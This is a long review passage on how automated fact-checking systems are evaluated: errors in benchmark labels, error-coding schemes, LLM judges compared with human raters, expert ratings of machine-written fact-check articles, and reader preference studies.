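Researchers had used language models to look for wrong labels before. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had a group of models relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers judged the examples on which the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing either answer. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels. On the fact-checking dataset, the models disputed 17.5% of the labels, and the researchers found 8.1% of all the labels wrong, so the original label was right in slightly more than half of the disputes.

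The corrections raised GPT-4's accuracy across the four datasets from 73% to 83%. They lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original labels, from 76% to 73%, moving it from second place to eighth out of nine. DeBERTa-v3 was not in the group whose disagreements prompted the review, and it had probably learned some of the mistakes in the original labels. Reviewing only the labels a model disagrees with can't lower that model's accuracy, but it can lower the accuracy of other models and so change the ranking.

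Later projects repeated the design. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people settle only the conflicts between two models and the dataset's labels, and the models' accuracy rose consistently, as expected from this kind of review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) had annotators sort disputed examples by cause instead of only deciding which side was right. They found 159 ambiguous examples and 68 model errors. The researchers corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate set so that models would not be penalized on questions without a clear answer.

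In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (August 2026), Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues compared nine systems on four benchmarks. They used similar categories, sorting a sample of 40 apparent errors into model errors, annotation mistakes and debatable cases. In one debatable case, the claim was that a protein "regulates" inflammation, while the abstract used the word "modulates".

The two annotators were language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They agreed on 72% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.55, and both attributed 38% of the sample to annotation mistakes or debatable labels. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than about five points between systems as possible noise. With only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 38% figure runs from about 24% to 53%. The two models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes,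 and no person checked their decisions.

Usmanova and colleagues describe annotation problems on SciFact as relatively rare, whereas Huang and colleagues found that the abstract did not support the label in 12 of their 29 disputes there. These findings are compatible because 12 faulty labels are only about 6% of the 188 claims. The best system in Usmanova's test was wrong on about 30% of SciFact claims, so a 6% rate of faulty labels would explain at most a fifth of its errors. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with only 15% of the labels, so the 12 faulty labels account for two-fifths of its disputes.

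## Coding wrong verdicts, unsupported statements and irrelevant context

A reference label shows whether a verdict is right, but not whether the text around it misquotes a source or includes irrelevant context. Raters find such faults by error coding. DeepFact used a list of error types to decide which mistakes to plant, but raters more often use such lists to find unplanted mistakes.

### Building and applying a code list

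Six codes cover the main faults in a fact-check:

| Code | Meaning | How a rater checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | The verdict differs from the one that the best evidence supports | Compare it with the reference label |
| Unsupported statement | The evidence does not back the statement, whether or not it is true | Read the cited source |
| Overstated evidence | The source points the same way but is weaker, narrower or less certain | Look for lost words such as "may" or "some" |
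| Invented citation | The cited source does not exist | Look for the source |
| Irrelevant context | The material does not bear on whether the claim is true | Ask whether the verdict would change if the material were false |
| Missing context | The text leaves out something a reader needs to judge the claim | Compare it with evidence from elsewhere |

Overstated evidence and invented citations are kinds of unsupported statement, so raters need a rule for choosing between codes. The simplest rule is to use the narrowest code that fits. Missing context is the hardest to code because there are no words to mark and the rater has to know what the text left out.

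Raters can apply codes to a claim, a sentence or a span (the exact words at fault). Spans show an editor what to change, but two raters may mark different words for the same fault. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives partial credit for overlap. If one rater marks "doubled in 2023" and another marks only "doubled", the seven shared characters make up all of the shorter span and 47% of the longer one, which gives an F1 of 0.64. If a match also requires the same code and the raters chose different codes, the score is 0.

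Some code lists let raters put several codes on the same words. Exclusive codes are easier to count, but they force raters to choose when a sentence has two faults. Severity is a separate decision. In the machine translations that Kasner and colleagues studied, professional translators had marked each error as minor or major. Without that distinction, a fact-check that misspells a senator's name has the same error count as one that names the wrong senator.

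Researchers usually test the instructions in pilot rounds, where disagreements show which definitions are unclear. For one of their tasks, Kasner and colleagues refined the guidelines over several rounds and kept the best 50 of the 230 people who took a qualification test. They also tried language models as raters. Removing the detailed guidelines lowered F1 against the researchers' own coding from 0.16 to 0.09 for one model and from 0.23 to 0.19 for another.

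In double coding, two raters independently label the same items so that researchers can measure their agreement. Adjudication then settles any conflicts. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version of this process, used to build the test set for a competition between fact-checking systems. One annotator collected evidence and chose a verdict, and another chose a verdict from that evidence alone. If the verdicts differed, two more annotators repeated the work, and if their verdicts also differed, the organisers discarded the claim.

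This gives clean labels, but it probably also removes many of the claims that are hardest to judge. The entry test for annotators was less strict, requiring more than 50% accuracy on verdicts for training claims drawn at random from the 2024 test set. About two-thirds of the claims in that set were "refuted", so someone who always gave that answer would probably have passed the verdict part of the test.

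The tags that X users pick when they rate a Community Note are also a code list, but without training or adjudication.

### A coded example

Suppose someone posts that accidents on Mill Road have doubled since the town opened a cycle lane there. Police records show 12 accidents in the year before the lane opened and 11 in the year after, so the reference label is "refuted". The table codes an invented fact-check of this claim sentence by sentence:

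| Sentence | What the cited source contains | Code | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The claim is false." | No source cited | None, because the verdict is right | – |
| "The lane cost £400,000 and carries 600 cyclists a day." | A newspaper article gives both figures | Irrelevant context | Minor |
| "Cycle lanes reduce accidents." | A study found fewer accidents in six of ten cities | Overstated evidence | Major |
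| "Residents say they feel safer." | The cited council survey does not exist | Invented citation, irrelevant context | Major |
| "Police recorded 11 accidents there last year." | The cited newspaper article has no accident figures | Unsupported statement | Minor |
| Whole text | No figure for the year before the lane opened | Missing context | Major |

A comparison of verdicts would score this fact-check as correct, but nothing in it shows that the claim is false. If there had been only five accidents in the year before the lane opened, the claim would be true, and the system could have written the same text and verdict.

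The error rate depends on how the researcher counts. All four sentences after the verdict have some fault. One has the code "unsupported statement", but three are unsupported if the researcher includes overstated evidence and the invented citation. A checker that searched the whole web for each statement might accept the sentence about the 11 accidents, because the figure is true, and the one about the cost, because it is true and the checker does not check relevance. If the list allowed only one code per sentence, the sentence about residents would lose one of its two codes, and the count of irrelevant context might fall from two to one.

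### Claims about videos, and one strict judge

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, used seven mutually exclusive labels. They put 2,109 questions on medicine, economics and general knowledge to Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model that can search YouTube and cite videos. Its answers yielded 11,943 claims, each citing one video.

Three LLM judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. They labeled claims as supported, contradicted, overstated, understated or unverifiable, with two more labels for claims that misread the speaker's tone and claims about events after the upload date. "Unverifiable" is close to "unsupported statement" in the list above, since it covers specific details, such as numbers and names, that don't appear in the video's text.

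To check the judges, two people labeled 49 claims and agreed on 43 (87.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 94%). The researchers considered this high enough for each annotator to label further claims alone. They report no kappa, and they later describe the 49 as "flagged claims". If most of these were unsupported, chance could account for much of the agreement.

The table compares the judges with each annotator and shows how many claims they rejected in answers to general-knowledge questions. The last column is calculated from the share of each error label.

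| Judge | Agreement with annotator 1 (102 claims) | Agreement with annotator 2 (101 claims) | Claims rejected | Claims rejected, leaving out "overstated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 95.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% | 90.1% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 18.7% | 7.4% |

GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that annotator 1 had accepted, which the researchers attributed to its stricter use of "overstated". Grok made the opposite mistake more often, accepting 14 claims that annotator 1 had rejected. All three judges agreed more with annotator 2, but the annotators labeled different claims, so the difference could come from the annotators or the claims.

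GPT-5.2 rejected about three times as many claims as the other judges, and nearly all of the difference comes from one code. One video said that about 40% of cases of retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, result from a faulty gene that can be "both inherited and acquired". Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a parent passes on the mutation in about 40% of cases. Whether the error rate is 6% or 19% depends largely on how many such claims a judge accepts.

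The three judges agreed less on the type of error than on whether there was one. They gave the same yes-or-no answer for 87.7% of the claims, but they chose the same error label for only one of five examples that the researchers present in detail. In another, the video gave a figure of 19% but the claim gave 14%. GPT-5.2 labelled this overstated, Grok labelled it unverifiable, and Gemini 3 Flash used "unsupported", which was not on the list of labels. "Contradicted" would have fitted best. The overall error rate is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by type.

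The judges also read only text, so they could not confirm anything shown only on screen. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for 997 claims, half of which had been judged unsupported. The number of supported claims rose by about 125, equal to roughly a quarter of the previously unsupported claims.

Missed errors could raise the rate again. Annotator 2 found no errors in the 50 or so claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted, but zero errors in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. On the medical questions, the judge accepted 96% of the claims and rejected 3.8%, so even a small error rate among the accepted claims could add more errors than the judge had found.

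### What wrong labels do to a reported error rate

As part of their comparison of training methods, Amatya and colleagues audited 300 claims to measure how often automatic labels were wrong in each direction. They chose the claims so that each combination of VeriScore's verdict (supported or not) and a language model's relevance label was about equally common. Two of the researchers then labeled all 300 without seeing the automatic labels.

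Raters had the claim, its surrounding sentences and up to ten search results. A claim counted as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names and dates. "Cannot tell" counted as unsupported in the agreement calculation. For relevance, raters assumed the claim was true and judged whether it gave information requested in the prompt. They chose "irrelevant" when unsure.

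The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of claims for support (kappa 0.50) and on 84% for relevance (kappa 0.54). Where they agreed, they confirmed the automatic labels at very different rates:

| Automatic label | Confirmed by both annotators |
|---|---|
| Supported | 97% |
| Unsupported | 65% |
| Relevant | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 55% |

When VeriScore accepted a claim, it was nearly always right, but about a third of its rejections were wrong. A reported error rate can be corrected as follows:

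corrected error rate = 0.03 × share accepted + 0.65 × share rejected

The untrained model's biographies contained 27.6 claims on average. VeriScore accepted 12.0 of them (43%) and rejected the rest (57%). The corrected error rate is 0.03 × 0.43 + 0.65 × 0.57, or 38%. For answers to general factual instructions, the same calculation lowers the error rate from 32% to 23%. In both cases, the correction removes roughly 30% of the reported errors.

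If the confirmation rates are the same for every model, the correction leaves the ranking of models unchanged but shrinks a 10-point difference between two models to about 6 points. The correction is rough because the rates leave out the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed about support, and because the audit included only 50 claims from each model, too few to show whether the rates vary between models.

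Leaving out claims that annotators disagree on also makes the checker look more accurate. VeriScore matched the annotators' label on 84% of the claims they agreed on, which looks better than the annotators' 78% agreement with each other. Its agreement with each annotator separately was 80% and 75%.

The relevance labels had a bigger problem, because nearly half of the claims the language model marked irrelevant were relevant, even though the annotators chose "irrelevant" whenever they were unsure. Filtering out the claims marked irrelevant had lowered the untrained model's precision, averaged over its biographies, by 6.8 points. If the filter was as likely to be wrong about supported claims as about the rest, the true drop would be nearer 4 points. Amatya and colleagues call the measured drop an upper bound.

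Some context was clearly irrelevant. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. VeriScore counted the statements about garden designers as supported.

The annotators also found that 24 items, or 8% of the sample, were not claims. For example, VeriScore had treated the bare titles of songs by the singer Mindy Smith as claims and labeled them supported. A code list therefore needs a category for items that raters can't judge, or raters will have to force those items into other categories.

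### People grading the evidence

Irrelevant evidence can also lower a system's score. The AVeriTeC competitions count a verdict as correct only if the evidence behind it scores above a threshold, so the Mill Road fact-check could fail despite its correct verdict. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) describes the first competition. Its organisers paired each retrieved question and answer with one from the reference evidence, then scored the pairs with METEOR, which compares the words in two texts.

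They then asked the competing teams to check the scores by hand. Thirteen teams each graded 30 sets of evidence, five of which were test items with known answers. Graders discarded evidence that was empty, unintelligible or unrelated to the claim, chose the verdict it supported, and gave it one to five points on each of five criteria:

- **Coverage:** how much of the reference evidence it contained.
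- **Coherence:** whether it made sense as a whole.
- **Repetition:** whether it repeated itself.
- **Consistency:** whether its parts contradicted one another.
- **Relevance:** whether it bore on the claim.

After filtering, 278 graded sets remained. About 71% scored four or five for relevance, but 36% scored only one or two for coverage. Low coverage isn't always a fault, because different evidence can settle the same claim. For example, South Africa's average alcohol consumption in litres and its rank among African countries can each help check a claim about how much its people drink.

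The automatic score had almost no correlation with the human grades, at 0.005 for coverage, 0.008 for relevance and 0.117 for repetition, the highest of any criterion. One set of evidence scored well because its wording resembled the reference, although it gave different numbers. Another got five points from the graders on every criterion but a low automatic score, because its length and wording differed from the reference. Both methods still ranked the teams similarly, though the sample was small.

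The systems also reached verdicts that graders thought the evidence didn't justify. When graders thought there was not enough evidence to decide, the systems still answered "refuted" 60% of the time. The Mill Road fact-check also reaches a verdict without enough evidence, although that verdict happens to be right.

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2026), in *Ev2R*, used the same 278 grades to test a replacement for the word-matching score. Ev2R has two halves. In one, a language model splits the retrieved and the reference evidence into atomic facts. Precision is the share of retrieved facts that the reference supports, and recall is the share of reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports. For the other half, a smaller model estimates the probability that the retrieved evidence leads to the correct verdict. The final score is the average of F1 and this probability:

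Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × P(correct verdict)

If the reference supports three of four retrieved facts, and the retrieved evidence covers two of five reference facts, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.52. With a probability of 0.9 for the correct verdict, the score is 0.71.

The table gives rank correlations with the human grades. The last column concerns whether the retrieved evidence led to the same verdict as the reference evidence.

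| Scorer | Coverage | Relevance | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, as in the 2024 competition | 0.005 | 0.008 | −0.029 |
| METEOR without the pairing step | 0.229 | 0.062 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o, without reference evidence | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.240 |
| Ev2R with GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.297 | 0.500 |

Ev2R is clearly better, but a correlation of 0.32 is still weak, and it was hardly better at judging relevance than GPT-4o was without any reference evidence. It did best on verdicts partly because half of its score is an estimate of the verdict.

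The human grades are also noisy. The standard deviation of all the coverage scores is 1.32 points. The human grades for coverage also have a standard deviation of 1.12 points, which seems to be the spread between graders of the same evidence. If so, only about 28% of the variation reflects real differences in the evidence, and even a perfect scorer could not reach a correlation above about 0.53 with individual grades. Akhtar and colleagues found more agreement on verdicts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.727.

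They also altered the evidence to see how the scores would change. When they removed a large part of it, recall fell by 60%, as it should. When they shuffled the text at random, which they expected to destroy its meaning, recall fell by only 6%.

The 2025 competition adopted Ev2R but used only recall, so that systems would not lose points for useful background that the annotators had left out. Systems therefore lose no points for irrelevant context either, though it uses up some of the ten questions that count. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) kept the same approach for claims that combine text and pictures. When evidence includes an image, a model also compares that image with the reference image and scores it from 0 to 10, and a score below 8 cancels the match.

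The recall threshold in that competition was 0.3. Claims in the test set have about three pieces of reference evidence on average, so a system could pass on a typical claim by finding one of them and filling the other nine places with irrelevant material.

### Whether citations support the text

In the Mill Road example, the fact-check cites a newspaper article for a figure that isn't in it. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested explanations for such faults. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all long out of date, explain the verdicts on 100 political claims, citing numbered pieces of evidence. For each explanation they picked one piece of evidence and removed every citation to it. Annotators then read that evidence and marked all the sentences that should cite it. If these were the sentences that had originally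 cited it, the citations were probably sound.

Xing and colleagues ran nine pilot rounds with control questions to select annotators. In one type of question they had deleted the correct sentence, so the right answer was that no sentence should cite the evidence. One wrong answer to a control question disqualified a candidate. In the main study, which had 68 annotators, they removed anyone who scored below 70% on a new set of controls.

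Five people annotated each claim by marking a set of sentences. Plain kappa counts partly overlapping sets as complete disagreement, so the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of sentences both people marked to sentences either marked. If one annotator marks sentences 2 and 3 and another marks only 3, the distance is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

Annotator agreement was moderate to good for the explanations by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and lowest for those by Llama 2, which often copied example citations from its instructions. The same annotators can therefore look less reliable when they judge worse text.

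GPT-4's citations matched the annotators' choices with an F1 of 0.74 when GPT-4 had selected the evidence itself and 0.63 when people had selected it. For the other two models, F1 was about 0.5 in both cases. A citation that differs from an annotator's choice isn't necessarily wrong, because the annotator may have missed the right sentence or marked a different one that also fits.

Xing and colleagues also had language models do the annotators' task, and the results for GPT-4's explanations reversed. With GPT-4 as the annotator, explanations based on human-selected evidence scored higher, at 0.69 compared with 0.62. The researchers conclude that human-selected evidence produces better citations, but they base this on the model annotators, which could check every piece of evidence. The human annotators checked one piece per claim and found either no difference or the opposite.

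The choice of model annotator also changed the absolute figures, as it did in the video audit. Every citation was rated sound enough to pass in 31% of GPT-4's explanations with human-selected evidence when GPT-4 was the annotator, 66% when it was GPT-3.5 and 19% when it was Mistral.

Later audits have moved from short explanations to longer answers. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello cite a 2025 audit of deep research agents by Venkit and colleagues, in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the system. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's own audit, the cited video supported 81% to 96% of claims, depending on the subject and the judge. The two audits used different kinds of source and different judges, so these ranges don't show that video citations are more accurate than text citations.

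## Professional fact-checkers rate and rank machine-written articles

Error codes show an editor what is wrong with a text, but not whether it is good enough to publish, so researchers have people score or rank whole texts. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues had annotators rank short explanations of verdicts on coverage of the important points, non-redundancy, non-contradiction and overall quality. The annotators agreed poorly. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) gives alphas of 0.32 for overall quality, 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for non-redundancy and −0.1 for non-contradiction, which is worse than chance. Atanasova and colleagues suspected that ties and one-place differences in rank had lowered the figures.

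Raters have more to disagree about when they judge whole articles. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* reports the main test with professional fact-checkers, for which Sahnan and colleagues built a system called QRAFT.

### How QRAFT writes an article

QRAFT starts with a claim, its verdict and the documents a fact-checker consulted. It doesn't look for evidence or decide whether the claim is true, so the test covers only the writing.

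Three AI agents produce each article. A planner summarizes each document in bullet points and drafts an outline, following guidelines based on what experts asked for in interviews. A writer turns the outline into an article. The planner compares the article with the guidelines and can revise the outline for another attempt, up to five times. An editor then asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages and lists edits, which the writer makes. This review can also run up to five times. The planner and writer use GPT-4o mini and the editor uses GPT-4o, both long out of date. One article costs about six cents.

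Sahnan and colleagues compared QRAFT with two baselines: a single prompt to GPT-4o mini ("plain GPT") and Storm, an existing system for writing Wikipedia-style articles, which they adapted to the task. On a test set of 1,227 claims, QRAFT did best on most automatic measures. Its FActScore, using the published fact-checks as evidence, was 83%, compared with 74% for plain GPT. It also cited more than 90% of the available sources, while plain GPT cited about 30%.

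### Twelve claims, four articles each

For the expert test, the researchers collected 12 claims about climate change that various organisations had already checked. Each expert received a claim with four articles about it, one from each system and the published one, without knowing which was which. The expert scored every article from one to five on five scales:

- **Relevance:** whether the article clearly states the claim and the verdict, and whether its content supports the verdict.
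- **Comprehensibility:** whether a reader without background knowledge could follow it.
- **Importance:** whether it explains why the claim was worth checking.
- **Evidence presentation:** whether it builds an argument from the evidence or only summarises it.
- **Publishability:** how much work it would need before publication.

| Scale | Published article | QRAFT | Plain GPT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
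| Relevance | 5.00 | 4.47 | 4.41 | 3.75 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.66 | 4.16 | 3.91 | 3.50 |
| Importance | 3.25 | 3.75 | 2.83 | 3.41 |
| Evidence presentation | 4.79 | 3.45 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| Publishability | 4.83 | 3.25 | 3.16 | 2.00 |

On the publishability scale, a five means that the article could be published as it is, a four that it needs some edits, a three that it could save time as a first draft, and a two that it offers ideas about structure but the expert would rather start from scratch. The experts therefore judged the published articles nearly ready to print, the QRAFT and plain GPT articles usable as drafts, and the Storm articles not worth editing.

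The experts also ranked the four articles by publishability. The published article clearly ranked first and Storm last. Most experts put QRAFT second, while plain GPT's rank varied, with a median of third.

Sahnan and colleagues do not report how many experts took part or how much they agreed. The average scores for comprehensibility, importance and publishability are all multiples of 1/12 (4.83 is 58/12, and 3.16 is 38/12 rounded down), as they would be if each article had received one rating. If so, no two experts scored the same article, so agreement can't be calculated.

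Over the 12 claims, QRAFT collected 39 points for publishability and plain GPT 38, a lead equal to one point on one article. Suppose the difference between two articles' scores varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of about one point. The average difference over 12 claims would then have a standard error of 0.29. QRAFT's average lead of 0.08 over plain GPT would be well within the noise, while the published articles' lead of 1.58 over QRAFT would be more than five standard errors. The rankings favor QRAFT a little more clearly, perhaps because raters had to choose between articles they had scored equally.

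The scores therefore show that professionals' articles were better, but they give little evidence about whether QRAFT's planning and editing improved on a single prompt, despite its large lead in the automatic measures. An article can contain many correct statements and still need a lot of work before publication.

### What the experts objected to

When the experts explained their scores, their most general complaint was that the machine articles were too elaborate. QRAFT and Storm discussed the evidence thoroughly but included details that did not help explain the verdict, which a rater with a code list would mark as irrelevant context. When several sources gave the same information, the articles, especially Storm's, tended to repeat it, whereas a professional would make the point once and cite all the sources together.

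The second complaint was that QRAFT presented facts without connecting them to the verdict. For example, one claim was that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. QRAFT's article reported how much carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels, but did not explain how this shows that people are responsible for a significant share of what is in the air. This fault would fall outside the error codes in the previous section or count as missing context, because every sentence in such an article can be true, relevant and properly cited.

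The experts also found that articles sometimes left out the context of a fact, presenting it as true in general when, according to the source, it held only in certain circumstances.

In interviews before the test, the experts predicted much of this. One expected AI to summarise the evidence when it should argue from it, and another doubted that it could judge which evidence was relevant. The ratings are weaker confirmation of these predictions if the same experts supplied both, as they may have. Even with the authors' names hidden, experts may have recognised machine-written articles by their wordy, repetitive style and looked harder for the faults they expected.

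The experts' comments also conflict with one of their scores. They gave QRAFT an average of 3.25 for publishability, slightly above "could save time". Yet they said that a complete QRAFT draft did not save them much time, because they would have to check every argument against its source, more strictly than they would for a human author. The draft was mainly useful for suggesting a structure for their own article, which is closer to the description of a score of two.

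Readers can easily mistake a score in the middle of a scale for the share of the work that is done. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) makes this point about its own test, in which the research group Epoch AI graded AI models by the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models met 65% of the requirements, but every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. A fact-check with one unsound argument has the same problem, because the editor has to find the fault before correcting it.

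### House style

All four articles scored below four on importance, and the published ones, at 3.25, scored lower than both QRAFT's and Storm's. The experts explained that some organisations don't require an article to say why the claim was checked and would accept one that didn't, although the experts' own organisation might have written it differently. QRAFT's guidelines reflect what the experts wanted, including a reason for checking the claim, so it did well on a criterion that had little effect on whether the experts would publish an article.

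The experts also disagreed about sources. Some said their organisations would have preferred official documents, while others would have accepted news reports about the same facts. An article that cites a newspaper for an emissions figure could get a four from one expert and a two from another, and its average of three would reflect neither opinion.

Ranking removes some of these differences. A strict expert can give all four articles low scores and still rank them in the same order as a lenient one. A dislike of the sources should also largely cancel out, because all the systems worked from the documents the original fact-checker used. Preferences about structure and length don't cancel out, because the articles differ in both. The published article may also have an advantage because it follows newsroom conventions that the raters partly share.

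Experts can disagree in the same way about individual claims. When specialists checked claims for *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reports, their alpha was only 0.39. Most of the disagreement was about strictness, which had also divided the students who labeled facts in biographies. For example, experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence justified "most" in the claim that most states openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council. The researchers could tell strictness apart from disagreement about the facts because they recorded the experts' reasons as well as their labels.

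### The LLM judge's scores

Sahnan and colleagues also had an LLM judge score the articles on four of the five scales, all but publishability. The judge was Prometheus 2, a small model that its developers tuned for grading text. It used scoring instructions that the researchers wrote with the experts. The table gives its scores, with the difference from the experts' scores in brackets.

| Scale | Plain GPT | Storm | QRAFT |
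|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.31 (−0.10) | 4.65 (+0.90) | 4.70 (+0.23) |
| Comprehensibility | 4.33 (+0.42) | 4.11 (+0.61) | 4.77 (+0.61) |
| Importance | 4.21 (+1.38) | 4.13 (+0.72) | 4.54 (+0.79) |
| Evidence presentation | 4.11 (+0.49) | 4.32 (+1.03) | 4.56 (+1.11) |

The judge gave higher scores than the experts in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Both ranked QRAFT first among the three systems on relevance, comprehensibility and importance. On evidence presentation, the judge ranked QRAFT first and plain GPT last, while the experts ranked plain GPT ahead of both QRAFT and Storm.

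The experts' preference for plain GPT (3.62) over QRAFT (3.45) may not be real, because the gap comes to only about two points in total over 12 articles. The judge scored QRAFT almost half a point higher than plain GPT. The safer conclusion is that, on the scale closest to the purpose of a fact-check, the judge found a clear improvement and the experts found none.

The judge and the experts also graded different articles. The judge's were on the 1,227 test claims, which cover many subjects, and the experts' were on the 12 climate claims. If climate articles are harder to write well, the judge's scores are higher partly because of the choice of claims. Running the judge on the articles the experts graded would easily settle this.

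One possible cause of the remaining difference is that language models favor text written by language models, a known bias that Sahnan and colleagues mention. A more capable judge may not help. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and were sometimes more biased.

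This bias could explain why the judge's scores were high, but it doesn't easily explain why QRAFT was ahead of plain GPT, since GPT-4o mini wrote both articles. Prometheus 2 was also not judging its own output. The bias would matter most in a comparison between machine-written and published articles, but the judge did not score the published ones.

A likelier reason for QRAFT's lead is the amount of evidence in its articles. Under the scoring instructions, the judge rates whether an article uses evidence to build an argument. QRAFT's articles cited three times as many of the sources as plain GPT's, and a judge could easily mistake a long list of cited facts for an argument. It might also fill in the missing step in the carbon dioxide article without noticing the gap, which an expert who is thinking of the reader will notice. The experts' complaint about extra detail fits this explanation,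 because the material that impressed the judge may be what the experts wanted to cut.

LLM judges can do better than experts at narrower tasks. In *NewsBench*, a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For instance, one report said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The review didn't include claims the judge had called true, so it doesn't show how often the judge accepted false ones. But it suggests using LLM judges to look for overstated details and people to decide whether the argument works.

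### Newer models and the 2026 competition

The expert test covers only 12 claims, all on one subject where the science is well documented. Plain GPT may do worse on claims about recent events, such as a new budget. The raters were all professionals, so the test doesn't show what ordinary readers would prefer. Today's models also write far better than GPT-4o mini, so the 1.58-point gap between QRAFT and the published articles may now be smaller.

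Expert rankings of articles by newer models are hard to find. The closest successor to the QRAFT test is a competition that Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) describe in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*. The competing systems received a claim, its verdict and the evidence, as QRAFT did, and wrote articles with citations. The organisers scored these automatically. They also planned to have an LLM judge choose the better-written article from each pair, and to turn its choices into Elo ratings, which work much like Bradley-Terry strengths. The plan does not mention expert raters. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* notes that automatic scoring makes it possible to compare many systems, but shifts the focus from how readers see an article to how closely it follows its sources.

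The result shows how much such a score can differ from what an editor wants. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the system that came second of 11, which used almost no AI-written prose. After an opening sentence, it took one sentence from each source, put "According to" and the website's name in front of it, and added the citation. It finished with a concluding sentence.

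The score was the average of four measures: how well the article and the published fact-check support each other's content, citation precision, citation recall, and the share of the sources cited. The template system scored 0.341, 0.299, 0.299 and 0.996, for an average of 0.484. It got the last figure, more than half the total, simply by citing every source. The winning system, with an average of 0.546, cited only 56% of the sources, but its citations passed the check more than twice as often.

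When Galat and Rizoiu had language models write the articles instead, the scores fell by 0.026 with a smaller model and by 0.070 with a larger one. The trials covered only 29 and 50 claims. The models sometimes broke the strict citation format, and articles with this error received no citation points. The models' wording was also less similar to the published articles than the template's was.

The template system was also fitted to the grader, which used a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to check whether each cited sentence was supported. Before submitting, the system ran the same check with the same model and, if a sentence failed, tried the next one from the source. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their result concerns the scoring and that a template doesn't produce the fluent prose that fact-checking needs.

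On the experts' scale, a series of copied sentences would probably get a two for evidence presentation, the score for an article that mostly summarises its sources. One of the experts had predicted that AI would write this kind of article. In this competition, the copied sentences beat nine other teams.

Epoch AI's work hints that the complaint about extra detail also applies to models newer than GPT-4o. When Hong and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model in October 2026, to design a chart in Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a human designer produced a simple, clean chart. The fault is similar, but experts would have to read articles by such models to find out whether the articles share it.

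## What ordinary readers prefer, and whether it helps them

Professional fact-checkers ranked published articles well ahead of machine-written ones, but they are an unusual audience. Studies of ordinary readers measure three different outcomes:

- **Preference:** which of two texts a reader likes better.
- **Trust:** how willing a reader is to rely on a fact-checker.
- **Discernment:** how well a reader tells true claims from false ones.

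The usual measure of discernment is the share of true headlines a reader believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones scores 30 points. A reader with high trust in a fact-checker that calls every headline false would believe none of them and score zero.

### Ninety-nine readers compare health fact-checks

Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, tested whether readers preferred fact-checking articles written by people or by language models. They collected 1,498 false claims about COVID-19 from 2020 and the articles fact-checking organisations had written about them. GPT-4 and two other models, all long out of date, wrote articles on the same claims. The prompt asked for around 800 words, but the models' articles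 averaged 335, less than half the length of the human ones. For the reader test, the researchers therefore kept only human articles of 250 to 400 words, which left 167 pairs of similar length.

The 99 participants, all adults living in the United States, each read five random pairs of articles, with the order within each pair also random. The researchers said they were studying ways to respond to misinformation, and revealed only at the end that a language model had written half the articles. For each pair, readers used a seven-point scale to say which article had clearer language, which gave all the necessary information, and which was more persuasive.

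About 62% of the 495 responses favored the model's article on each question, and the rest favored the human article or neither. If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 58% to 66%. The actual interval is somewhat wider because each reader contributed five responses.

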